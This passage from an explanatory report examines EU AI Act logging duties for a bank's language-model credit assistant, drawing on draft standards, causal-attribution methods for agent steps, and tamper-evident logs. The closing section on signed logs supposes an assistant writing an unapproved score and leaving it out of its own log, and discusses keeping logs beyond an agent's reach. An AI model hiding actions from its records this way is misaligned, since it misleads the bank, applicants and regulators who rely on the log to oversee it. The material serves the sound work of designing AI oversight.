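The vendor depends on the bank for much of the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires the bank to inform the vendor only "where relevant". A vendor that wants repayment data or the officers' reasons for overriding scores is therefore safer securing them by contract. The Act also treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial-services law, which may be strict but were not written with language models in mind.

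### Investigating a serious incident

If the bank has reason to think the assistant presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the assistant and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If the bank identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, and then the authority. The vendor must report the incident under Article 73. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that this duty passes to the deployer if it cannot reach the provider.

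For the credit assistant, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the vendor must report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline.

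For Annex III systems, providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that built its own assistant could therefore have less to report, although it would still have to report discrimination.

After reporting the incident, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For instance, if the vendor suspects its scoring rule, it should inform them before rewriting the rule to see whether the refusals stop.

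This protection has two weaknesses when a system is built on another company's model. It applies only to the vendor, so the model provider can still replace the model behind an alias while the vendor is investigating. It also covers alterations to the system but does not expressly forbid deleting logs. An authority would probably conclude that a vendor that let the relevant log entries expire had failed to carry out the "necessary investigations", but an explicit duty to preserve those entries would be clearer.

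### When the model comes from another company

The vendor can change its own software but can't log what happens on the model provider's servers. Teichmann lists logging as one of the points where the duties of model providers, companies that build on models, and deployers meet. Article 25 is the Act's main provision on dividing these duties.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three cases in which someone else, such as the bank, takes over the vendor's role as provider. The first is when the bank puts its own name on the assistant, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is when it substantially modifies the assistant. The third is when it takes a general chat assistant that was not high-risk and starts using it to score borrowers.

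Fine-tuning on old loan files could count as a substantial modification, even if it does not make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. The duties to log, document and monitor would then pass to the bank. The original vendor would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

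Read literally, the same rule could make a model provider the provider of a high-risk system when it replaces the model behind an alias. If the vendor had not planned for the change and the assistant no longer complied, the model provider would be a third party that had substantially modified the system. An authority would probably hesitate to apply the rule this way to a company that may not know what its customers build. A vendor can reduce the uncertainty by staying on a fixed model version or by including planned updates in its conformity assessment.

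Article 25(4) gives the vendor its main claim on the model provider. The two companies must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs "to fully comply" with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This duty goes further than the model provider's duty to give information to every company building on its model, because the agreement must cover what the particular vendor needs.

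The vendor could reasonably ask for several things:

- the exact model version behind each reply, and notice before it changes;
- a request number that both companies store, so that they can join their logs;
- preservation of the serving records for a particular request after an incident.

The claim to version numbers seems the easiest to defend, because the log has to help identify substantial modifications. The claim to all stored prompts and replies is weaker, because the assistant can record the same text itself. The Act does not settle any of this, and a small vendor may have to accept the model provider's standard terms. The AI Office is allowed, but not required, to publish voluntary model terms for such contracts.

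The Digital Omnibus strengthened the vendor's position by adding breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A model provider that refuses to agree on the necessary information therefore risks a fine, although it can still decline to sell to the vendor.

Model providers may also invoke trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, and paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and involves no exchange of information. This looks like a drafting error, especially since, under recital 88, the written agreement should not compromise trade secrets.

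Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the duty to conclude an agreement, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its model's weights may therefore need an agreement with every vendor that uses them in a high-risk system. Vendors can download the weights without the developer ever knowing, so it is hard to see how an authority would enforce this duty.

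### When one company makes both the model and the system

If the model provider also sold its own credit assistant, the AI Office would supervise that product under the amended Article 75. The provider would report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The bank would still answer to its national supervisor unless it belonged to the same corporate group as the provider. An inquiry into one refused loan could therefore involve two supervisors, one examining the provider's logs and the other the bank's.

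National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even if one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their regulated services. A bank that developed its own model and credit assistant would normally stay under its financial supervisor.

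Where the AI Office is responsible, Article 75a(6) allows it to order a company to explain its system and to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. A company that ignores the order risks a fine. Such an order could require the company to keep logs well beyond six months, but it cannot recover entries already deleted. An order to "retain" data also probably could not make a company start recording events that it has never logged.

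This power adds to those that the AI Office shares with national market surveillance authorities. In the original example, where the vendor and the model provider are separate companies, the national authority would have no equivalent power under this article. It could demand the logs, but only before the bank deleted them. The Commission is still settling the procedure for its own cases. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supported the draft rules on limitation periods and access to case files, but recommended better protection for third parties that supply information.

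### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes critical infrastructure systems. The articles above give the applicant no right to see the log.

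The bank might explain that the assistant gave the application a score of 612, that the bank's policy requires 650, and that the loan officer reviewed the file and followed the recommendation. To give this explanation, it would need records of the score, the policy in force and the officer's action. It would not obviously have to explain why the model produced 612, because the Act's wording refers to the main elements of the decision, not the model's workings.

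*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the more demanding view that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. If the assistant had misread a payslip, the applicant could contest the error only after learning which income figure it used, and the bank could supply that figure only if the assistant had recorded it. BEUC's interpretation gives the right a much clearer practical purpose, although the article does not state such a test.

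Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent right. An applicant refused by a bank today would probably do better to rely on the GDPR.

### The dispute over open wording

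There is a good case for not specifying what the log must contain, because a credit assistant, an exam-marking tool and a medical device can fail in different ways. A fixed list might require useless entries from one and miss vital ones from another, and it might go out of date quickly. The legislators wrote a list for biometric systems but chose not to write one for credit scoring. On this view, the vendor has to work out what could go wrong and log the events that would reveal it.

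The opposing argument is that the Act gives authorities access to a log whose contents nobody has specified. The vendor designs the log, and under Article 43 the provider of a credit system carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside body. An authority might not look at the log until someone has been harmed.

Suppose two vendors sell credit assistants. One product logs only the time, application number, score and officer's name. The other also logs the model version, prompt, retrieved passages, each tool call and the reason for any override. In March, the refusal rate for self-employed applicants suddenly rises.

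With the short log, the bank can match application numbers to its loan files and see the rise, but it cannot tell whether the model provider changed the model, the vendor changed a scoring rule, or the assistant started retrieving a different lending policy. The full log lets the bank check each possibility, though it may need further tests to establish the cause.

The open wording gives an authority good grounds for finding the short log inadequate, because one of the log's purposes is to identify substantial modifications, and the short log cannot do this when the model changes. The wording is much less helpful for choosing between the full log and one that stores version numbers but no prompts. Both could serve the three purposes to some degree, and the one without prompts is cheaper and holds less personal data.

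The Act's open wording also makes it harder to compare products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. If vendors record different events, an authority may struggle to tell whether incidents in their products share a cause, such as an update to the same model.

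Going by the Act's wording, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before credit systems need any log. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the August date before the Omnibus postponed the logging rules. The sixteen-month gap probably matters little in practice while the high-risk classification itself is postponed. European banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

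A more lasting problem is that none of the three purposes in Article 12(2) is to explain a decision to the person it affects. A vendor could design a log that serves all three but omits the income figure the applicant wants to dispute. Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. An applicant who writes to the bank in the eighth month may still have a right to one after the bank has lawfully deleted the log entries behind the decision, unless financial-services law requires the bank to keep them longer.

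Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for overregulating high-risk systems and dismisses the Omnibus as a largely cosmetic change that bought time. The charge of overregulation may be fair for the high-risk rules as a whole, since a vendor has to prepare documentation, monitoring and a conformity assessment as well as logs. It is less convincing for logging, because a vendor can satisfy much of Article 12 with records that a well-run bank would want anyway.

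Leaving the log's contents open seems defensible when a system's vendor has thought carefully about its risks, but it gives much less protection against a vendor that has not. After the March refusals, an authority could fine the vendor that kept the short log, but it could not recover the version numbers that the assistant never recorded.

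## What the technical standards say a log must contain

A vendor that finds Article 12 too general would normally look to a harmonised standard for details, but in December 2026 there was none for logging. The only harmonised standard in force under the Act covered quality management. Committees had drafted two logging standards, one European and one international.

### From a legal phrase to an engineering requirement

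Article 12 is an "essential requirement" in product law. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a preview of the draft quality-management standard, defines this as a requirement that sets the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with, but not the technical solutions. At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write standards that provide those solutions. The Commission then checks each standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal. After that, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

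Following a standard is voluntary. A vendor may use other standards or its own solution, but it then has to persuade the authority that it complies without the presumption of conformity. Every vendor is currently in this position for logging.

Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and the draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, turns this into more specific requirements. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a preview of the draft, the provider must identify hazardous situations and look up their characteristics in a table of traceability levels. One of these characteristics is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

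The vendor of the credit assistant would have to decide whether a discriminatory refusal can cause irreversible harm, perhaps because the applicant loses the chance to buy a home. If so, the six-month legal minimum would probably be too short, because discrimination may only become visible over a year or more of refusals. The bank's own losses on bad loans would not lengthen the retention period, because the draft counts only damage to health and interference with fundamental rights as harm, plus damage to property, the environment or infrastructure that can lead to either.

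### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, requests standards in ten areas, including logging, risk management and cybersecurity. It replaced a 2023 request that predated the final Act. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, although the standards bodies had already reported significant delays.

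The two-sentence entry on logging calls for specifications for record keeping that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". The entry on accuracy is much more detailed and addresses how providers should select, declare and measure their metrics.

The Act relies on standards for technical detail, but the request's entry on logging refers the drafters back to the Act. Taken alone, that entry would leave the content of the log unsettled. However, the request also sets general requirements for all ten areas. Where applicable, a standard must include objectively verifiable criteria and practical methods for checking compliance. It must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. The drafters therefore have to add something testable, but they would struggle to justify requiring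 experimental techniques that few companies can use.

### The European draft, prEN 18229-1

The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If the credit assistant searches for a payslip and finds none, that can be an event. The draft's examples are mostly about machinery and infrastructure: temperature readings, processor load, security status and data quality. They also include changes in prediction accuracy, but not prompts, retrieved passages or tool calls.

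For a system built on someone else's model, the draft standard's most useful passage may be a note defining "traceability". For Article 12, the term means the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that contains only an alias for the model could hardly show that the versions matched. If the note survives into the final standard, the vendor will have a stronger argument for demanding exact version numbers from the model provider. The note does not mention finding the cause of a particular output or explaining it to the applicant.

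The rest of the draft follows the purposes in Article 12, with at least one clause for each on which events to log. Providers must also reassess over time which events to log. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes a table summarising these events. The table would largely settle whether the objection to M/613 also applies to the standard, but the free preview ends before it, in the first row of the table on traceability levels. DIN sells the full draft from €90.50.

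### The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970

The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, as necessary for applying the draft. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one relates it to the Act. A vendor will therefore probably need both.

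A preview of the November 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes the general requirements and the start of the clause on design. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An entry *can* include a timestamp, the component that produced it, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Entries about events *should* have timestamps. Logging functions *shall* allow someone to connect related entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

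The vendor decides, based on risk, which events the system detects, which of them count as relevant and which it logs. The vendor's own risk assessment therefore largely determines the log content that the Act and M/613 left open. One reason, given in the draft's introduction, is that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

In return, the vendor must document its reasoning. The draft lists fourteen items to include in the technical documentation as applicable, such as the criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of any timestamps, the structure of the log data, and what the system does when logging fails. For instance, the credit assistant's documentation would have to state whether the assistant keeps scoring applications when the log's storage is full. This gives an authority much more detail about the log than Annex IV requires. However, the vendor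 may cite privacy or limited storage or processing power as reasons for logging less.

The free preview shows only the headings of the later clauses. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the clauses themselves. It describes three kinds of trigger for logging, which would apply to the credit assistant roughly as follows.

| Trigger | Headings in the draft | Example at the bank |
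|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes | An application arrives and receives a score |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift | Identical test files begin to receive lower scores |
| Human oversight | No separate headings | A loan officer overrides a score |

VDE's summary of the information to log covers errors in the most detail. The log should contain the error code, message, severity, impact and system context. It should also record the failed operation and any retries, fallbacks, notices to users, escalation and recovery. The summary also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft separates required from recommended information, but the summary does not, so it is unclear which of these fields are compulsory.

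These fields suit conventional software failures better than a language model's mistakes. When a database is unavailable, the software logs an error code and perhaps three retries. But if the model misreads a payslip and writes a fluent summary with the wrong income, every component has worked normally, so there is no error to record. The log would reveal the mistake only if the vendor had also decided to store the relevant inputs and outputs.

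The draft calls for persistent storage and secure backups for logs that the law requires companies to keep. It does not expect companies to keep every log indefinitely. Access rules determine who may read, write or delete entries. Outside parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can keep the logs secure and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions would apply if, for example, the bank sent its logs to the vendor after an incident.

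An informative annex contains a sample information model, an example of how to organise the data. Companies can comply without using it, so two vendors could follow the standard and still produce logs that an authority cannot easily compare.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 covers the quality management system, meaning the internal procedures for complying with the Act, that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. The October 2025 draft previewed by CEN requires a provider to document a compliance strategy and choose how it will meet each essential requirement, including record-keeping. It also has clauses on suppliers, changes to the system, post-market monitoring and serious incidents.

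The vendor needs a procedure for deciding what to log and for responding when the model provider releases a new version. Following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Article 12, so a vendor with good procedures could still produce an inadequate log.

### Status in December 2026

| Standard | Status | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 | Part of the October 2025 draft; the final text is for sale |
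| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, under review by national standards bodies since May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 | Definitions and the first requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Final draft; European edition forecast for 14 June 2027 | Part of the November 2025 draft, up to the design clause |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the Act, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) gives the date of its citation. The status of ISO/IEC 24970 is less clear. In early December, a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but labels the European version a final draft. The "2026" may be the expected year of publication.

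EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If prEN 18229-1 appears on schedule and takes as long, vendors will have roughly three months before the logging rules apply to credit systems on 2 December 2027. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, before the forecast date for either logging standard, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

Vendors can buy the drafts, but a refused applicant or a journalist would also have to pay to find out what the log is supposed to contain. This could change once a standard is harmonised. In its request, the European Commission acknowledges a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and accepts that people may ask for access to them.

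None of the three standards covers general-purpose models as such. M/613 concerns high-risk systems, and all three texts address AI systems or the organisations that provide them. The European drafts mention general-purpose models when they repeat the Act's definition of a provider, but their stated scope does not include the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For logging purposes, the model is one component of the bank's system. The international draft has a heading on logging the development of machine-learning models for auditability, which is the closest any of the three comes to a lineage requirement.

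### What engineers already record

Many engineers already trace language-model applications to find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data they collect. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually the identifier of the operation that triggered it. One span can contain others, and all the spans for one loan application form its trace.

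OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add fields specific to language models, including the model the application requested, the model named in the response, the response's identifier, the temperature, top-p, the seed and the number of tokens. These fields are much closer to what an investigator of the credit assistant would need than sensor readings and error codes. The full text of prompts and replies is optional.

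The conventions can't replace the standards, because they do not set a retention period or require anyone to record a loan officer's reasons for an override. Engineers also often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which is enough to measure average response times but doesn't help an applicant whose trace they discarded. Field names also change, as in 2025, when the project renamed the field that identifies the model's supplier. The international draft's requirement to document the log's data structures would help someone reading the log years later.

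### One entry from the bank's log

The entry below records the credit assistant receiving a score from the model and storing it. "Standard" marks a field that appears, even if only as an option, in the public parts of the international draft or in VDE's summary. "Practice" marks a field that has a common name in OpenTelemetry. "Nobody" marks a field that appears in none of these sources, although the full European draft might include it.

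| Field | Example value | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-14T10:42:07+01:00 | Standard (recommended); practice |
| Component | Scoring module | Standard; practice |
| Event | Outcome of a user request | Standard |
| Severity | Information | Standard (optional) |
| Errors and retries | None | Standard |
| Links to related entries | Trace 9c41, parent span 04 | Standard, if needed to manage risk; practice |
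| Score requested and stored | 612 and 612 | Standard, if relevant to detecting an event |
| Prompt and reply | Stored in file 88213 | Standard, on the same condition; practice (optional) |
| Model requested | lending-model-latest | Practice |
| Model named in the response | lending-model-2028-02-20 | Practice |
| Model provider's response number | r-5520 | Practice |
| Temperature, top-p and seed | 0.2, 0.8 and 48213 | Practice |
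| Tokens in and out | 3,412 and 286 | Practice |
| Bank's application number | A-20391 | Nobody |
| Version of the lending policy | January 2028 | Nobody |
| Monthly income used | €2,940 | Nobody |
| Model provider's hardware and serving software | Unknown to the bank | Nobody |

A field's name guarantees little about what the field will contain. In this example, the response named a dated version, but the model provider's interface could have returned the alias again, and the bank would still have filled in both model fields correctly.

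The vendor could easily add the monthly income to the log by making it a required input to the tool call that writes the score. The applicant could then check the income against the payslip, but the log would show only the figure the model entered, which may not be the one that determined the score.

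## What a log must contain to show which step caused an outcome

To find out whether the monthly income of €2,940 in the sample log entry led to the score of 612, someone would have to change the income, rerun the rest of the process and see whether the score changed. A log can make this test possible only if it contains enough information to recreate the conditions under which the model ran.

The test is harder when a process has many steps. In an agent, a language model decides what to do next, such as which documents to retrieve and which tools to call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that an agent's audit trail must reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions, not just a model output. Even then, the order of the steps does not show which one caused the outcome. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*,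 works out mathematically what a log must contain for an investigator to identify that step.

### Four steps, one of them decisive

Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps, two of which have no effect on the outcome. The correct answer is therefore clear in advance, and any method of finding the cause can be checked against it. Adapted to the credit assistant, the steps could be:

1. The assistant picks one of two headings for its report, which affects nothing.
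2. It retrieves a lending policy, and is equally likely to find last year's stricter one (r = 1) or the current one (r = 0).
3. It picks one of two file names, which affects nothing either.
4. It makes a tool call that records a fail (t = 1) or a pass (t = 0). Nine times in ten, it records a fail under the old policy and a pass under the current one. Otherwise it does the reverse.

The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

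y = 0.5r + 0.5t

The value y is 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a referral to a senior officer, and 0 for an approval. In the run under investigation, the assistant retrieved the old policy and recorded a fail, so y = 1.

To measure the effect of one step, the investigator leaves the earlier steps as they were, has the assistant make that choice again many times, and compares the average outcome with the original. The result depends on how the investigator treats the later steps. If they all choose afresh as well, the result is the marginal total effect:

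TE_marg(k) = (average outcome with step k and all later steps redrawn) − y

If the investigator redraws the heading, the assistant also retrieves a policy again. It finds the old policy only half the time, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 and the heading scores −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of the chain, so no threshold could separate the irrelevant heading from the decisive retrieval.

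The alternative is to reuse the original randomness. Software makes a random choice by drawing a number, and in this chain the tool call follows the policy if its number is below 0.9. In the original run it drew 0.770. If the investigator supplies 0.770 again, the tool call still follows the policy, whichever policy the assistant now retrieves. This gives the common-random-numbers total effect:

TE_crn(k) = (average outcome with step k redrawn and later steps' random numbers reused) − y

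A new heading now changes nothing, so it scores 0. Half the time, a new retrieval finds the current policy and leads to an approval, so the retrieval still scores −0.50.

Both total effects include whatever a step changes through later steps. The direct effect leaves that out by making the later steps repeat their original actions:

DE(k) = (average outcome with step k redrawn and later steps' actions repeated) − y

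For the retrieval, the tool call is still recorded as a fail, so the average outcome is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from the retrieval's influence on the tool call.

| Step | Total effect, later steps redrawn | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Effect through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
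| File name (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With the original randomness, an irrelevant step always scores exactly 0, but a relevant step can also score 0. If the tool call originally drew 0.9 or higher, it does the opposite of what the policy implies. The old policy then leads to a pass and the current one to a fail, so the outcome is 0.5 either way. The retrieval therefore scores 0, even though it has a direct effect of size 0.25. This happened in 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs.

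That frequency is specific to this chain. The effects cancel exactly only because the retrieval and the tool call have equal weight, a setting Mahale kept as the worst case for the method. None of the other weights tested produced an exact zero. Nobody knows how often effects in real systems come close to cancelling, but an investigator who has the original random numbers can at least check why a step scored 0.

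### Different questions point to different steps

Mahale builds on the method Shah (2026) developed in *Causal Agent Replay*. The method redraws the later steps and attributes the outcome to the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, the last point where a new choice could have changed the result. On 60 simulated runs of the four-step chain, this rule always picked the tool call, while choosing the step with the largest common-random-numbers effect picked the retrieval in 52 runs.

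Both answers are reasonable. The refusal became hard to avoid at the tool call, which matters to someone designing a last-minute check, but a vendor trying to repair the assistant needs to know about the outdated policy. An applicant told only that "the tool call caused the refusal" could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so anyone who reports a cause should state which question it answers.

Some failures occur only when two steps go wrong together. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Mahale's single-step effects do not capture such combinations. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a simulated failure of this kind, the two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about 0. The number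 of combinations grows very quickly with the number of steps, so in practice the method has to sample them.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a step is responsible if at least one replacement written by a language model turns the failure into a success when the later steps are rerun. This is a practical way to find a repair, but with several attempts at each step, chance variation in the later steps could produce a success and make an irrelevant step look responsible.

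Redrawing also can't show whether a step mattered if the step always makes the same choice. At a temperature of zero, the model would normally pick the same tokens again, so the step would score 0 however much it mattered. Mahale therefore argues that every score of 0 should come with the share of redraws in which the choice changed.

The direct effect has a different weakness, since it partly describes a situation that would rarely arise. To calculate it for the retrieval, the investigator forces the tool call to record a fail even under the current policy, where the assistant would do so only one time in ten.

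### Reusing randomness in a language model

The artificial chain needs only one random number per step, but a language model draws one for every token. If the investigator changes an early step, the model receives a different prompt and computes different probabilities, so reusing the same random numbers no longer guarantees the same choices.

Suppose the original prompt gave "stable", "sufficient" and "low" probabilities of 55%, 33% and 12%, and the changed prompt gives them 45%, 33% and 22%. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in that order, in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the token whose share contains the random number. A random number of 0.50 selects "stable" in the original run but "sufficient" in the new one, because the boundary between them has moved from 0.55 to 0.45. If both runs use the same random number, they pick the same token 80% of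 the time.

A method called maximal coupling chooses the two tokens jointly, so that they match as often as the probabilities allow:

best possible agreement = Σ_i min(p_i, q_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i in the two runs. In this example, the result is 45% + 33% + 12% = 90%. The advantage is much greater with a realistic vocabulary. In Mahale's calculations, which used made-up probabilities instead of a real model, the best possible agreement stayed at 82% for vocabularies of 32 to 100,000 tokens. Sharing the random numbers gave between 63% and 0.4%.

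Maximal coupling requires the original probabilities. An investigator can get them from the log or by running the same model version again, but if the provider has retired that version, the log is the only source. Other parts of the software's state matter too. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) found that runs restarted from identical saved states could diverge from the original until the random-number generator's position was also restored.

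### Twelve requirements for a log

Mahale turns these conditions into a specification with four levels:

- **L0** is what the Act requires: technical documentation and a log in whatever detail the provider chooses.
- **L1** lets an investigator put the steps behind a decision in order.
- **L2** lets an investigator change one step and run the process again with the original randomness.
- **L3** supports an attribution that can withstand a challenge, including a challenge to its uncertainty.

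Requirements R1 to R4 lead to L1, R5 to R9 to L2, and R10 to R12 to L3. Grouping them by cost shows which ones companies would probably resist.

| Group | Requirements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and versions | R1: an identifier for the whole decision, the order of its steps, and the earlier output each step used. R2: the type of each step. R4: the version of the fixed rule that determines the outcome. R7: the exact model, software and hardware. R8: whether each tool can safely run again. R12: whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Low; mostly a matter of format |
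| Stored content | R3: every step's inputs and outputs, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the content available elsewhere. R9: the outside data each tool read, and when | Grows with the number of decisions |
| Recorded randomness | R5: a key from which the software can recreate each random draw | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| Output probabilities | R6: the model's probabilities at each draw, or a sufficient summary | Highest |
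| Retention | R10: keeping the log as long as the technical documentation | Requires a change of policy |
| A key shared between companies | R11: a common identifier in every company's records and a list of who holds which part, unless one company answers for the whole trace | Requires cooperation |

The bank's sample entry from the previous section would meet much of L1, because it links to earlier steps and stores the prompt and reply. R4 is harder to meet, because the rule that determines the outcome must not involve a language model. "Refuse if the score is below 650" qualifies, but a loan officer's judgment is not a fixed rule. The bank could therefore measure what pushed the score below 650 more easily than what persuaded the officer.

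The entry also contains a seed, which is not quite enough for R5. A typical random-number generator produces numbers in sequence, so one extra model call in the rerun would give every later step a different number. Mahale derives each number from the decision, the step and the repetition alone. This change may take no extra work for a company that controls the sampling, but the bank and its vendor don't control the sampling when the model runs on the provider's servers.

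R6 could require a lot of storage. For the 286-token reply in the sample entry and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full record would contain 28.6 million probabilities, or about 57 megabytes at two bytes each. Attribution would still be possible without them, but the estimates would be less precise.

R8 prevents an investigation from causing new harm. A rerun can safely search the lending policies again, but it must not send the applicant a second refusal letter. The record should state that the rerun skipped this step, because an unrecorded substitution could distort the result.

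R12 addresses cases where a step's direct effect and its effect through later steps have opposite signs. For example, a retrieved document might directly support approval but also prompt a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's examples, the total effect is +0.30 and the direct effect is −0.10, so the effect through later steps is +0.40. Reporting only the ratio of the effect through later steps to the total would give a figure of 133%, which makes no sense as a share.

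The specification follows from the calculations, but no company has tried to comply with it, and its cost estimates rest on reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale also planned to test whether common measures in monitoring tools, such as a step's duration or length, identify the steps that caused a decision, but could not because no live regulated system was available. Shah's demonstrations likewise used simulated tools.

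The Act does not require vendors to trace causes to individual components. A vendor could therefore comply and still be unable to tell which retrieval or tool call led to a refusal, even when it has to investigate a serious incident. Mahale suggests that the Commission's forthcoming guidance on monitoring plans could include the requirements on randomness, probabilities, software versions and outside data.

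### Signed logs can still be incomplete

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Many proposals use a hash chain, in which every entry carries a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_{i−1} is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose result changes unpredictably with any change to its input. If someone edited the score in entry 50, the fingerprints from that entry on would no longer match. A digital signature can also show who produced the record.

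Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software vendor JFrog, note in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the record is complete or true, or prevent anyone from deleting it. Their design links signed records of an AI agent's work to the resulting code change or decision, and keeps the logs and signing key where the agent cannot reach them. They do not report using the design in operation.

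*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) shows that a log can pass verification even after losing entries. Its test system checks an agent's tool calls and saves each decision in a hash chain before returning it to the agent's software. In 70 runs with faults such as crashes and full storage, the log kept every decision the system had returned. When Shaw let the database confirm each entry before saving it to disk, crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that the agent's software had already received. Every chain still passed verification because losing the newest entries leaves the remaining links intact.

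Saving the record before sending the decision took about 45% of the server time per decision. On a laptop, one customer's chain typically handled 58 decisions a second, which would be plenty for most lenders. Saving first also left records of decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so a recorded permission does not prove that the action took place. The bank could have the same problem if its log showed that the assistant had permission to write a score, but not whether the database stored it.

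*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the more general limit that a log alone cannot show that nothing was left out of it. Suppose the assistant wrote 1,000 scores last month, all with the required approval. If it had also written one unapproved score and left it out of the log, the log would be identical. Signatures and hash chains would not help, because they protect only entries that were logged.

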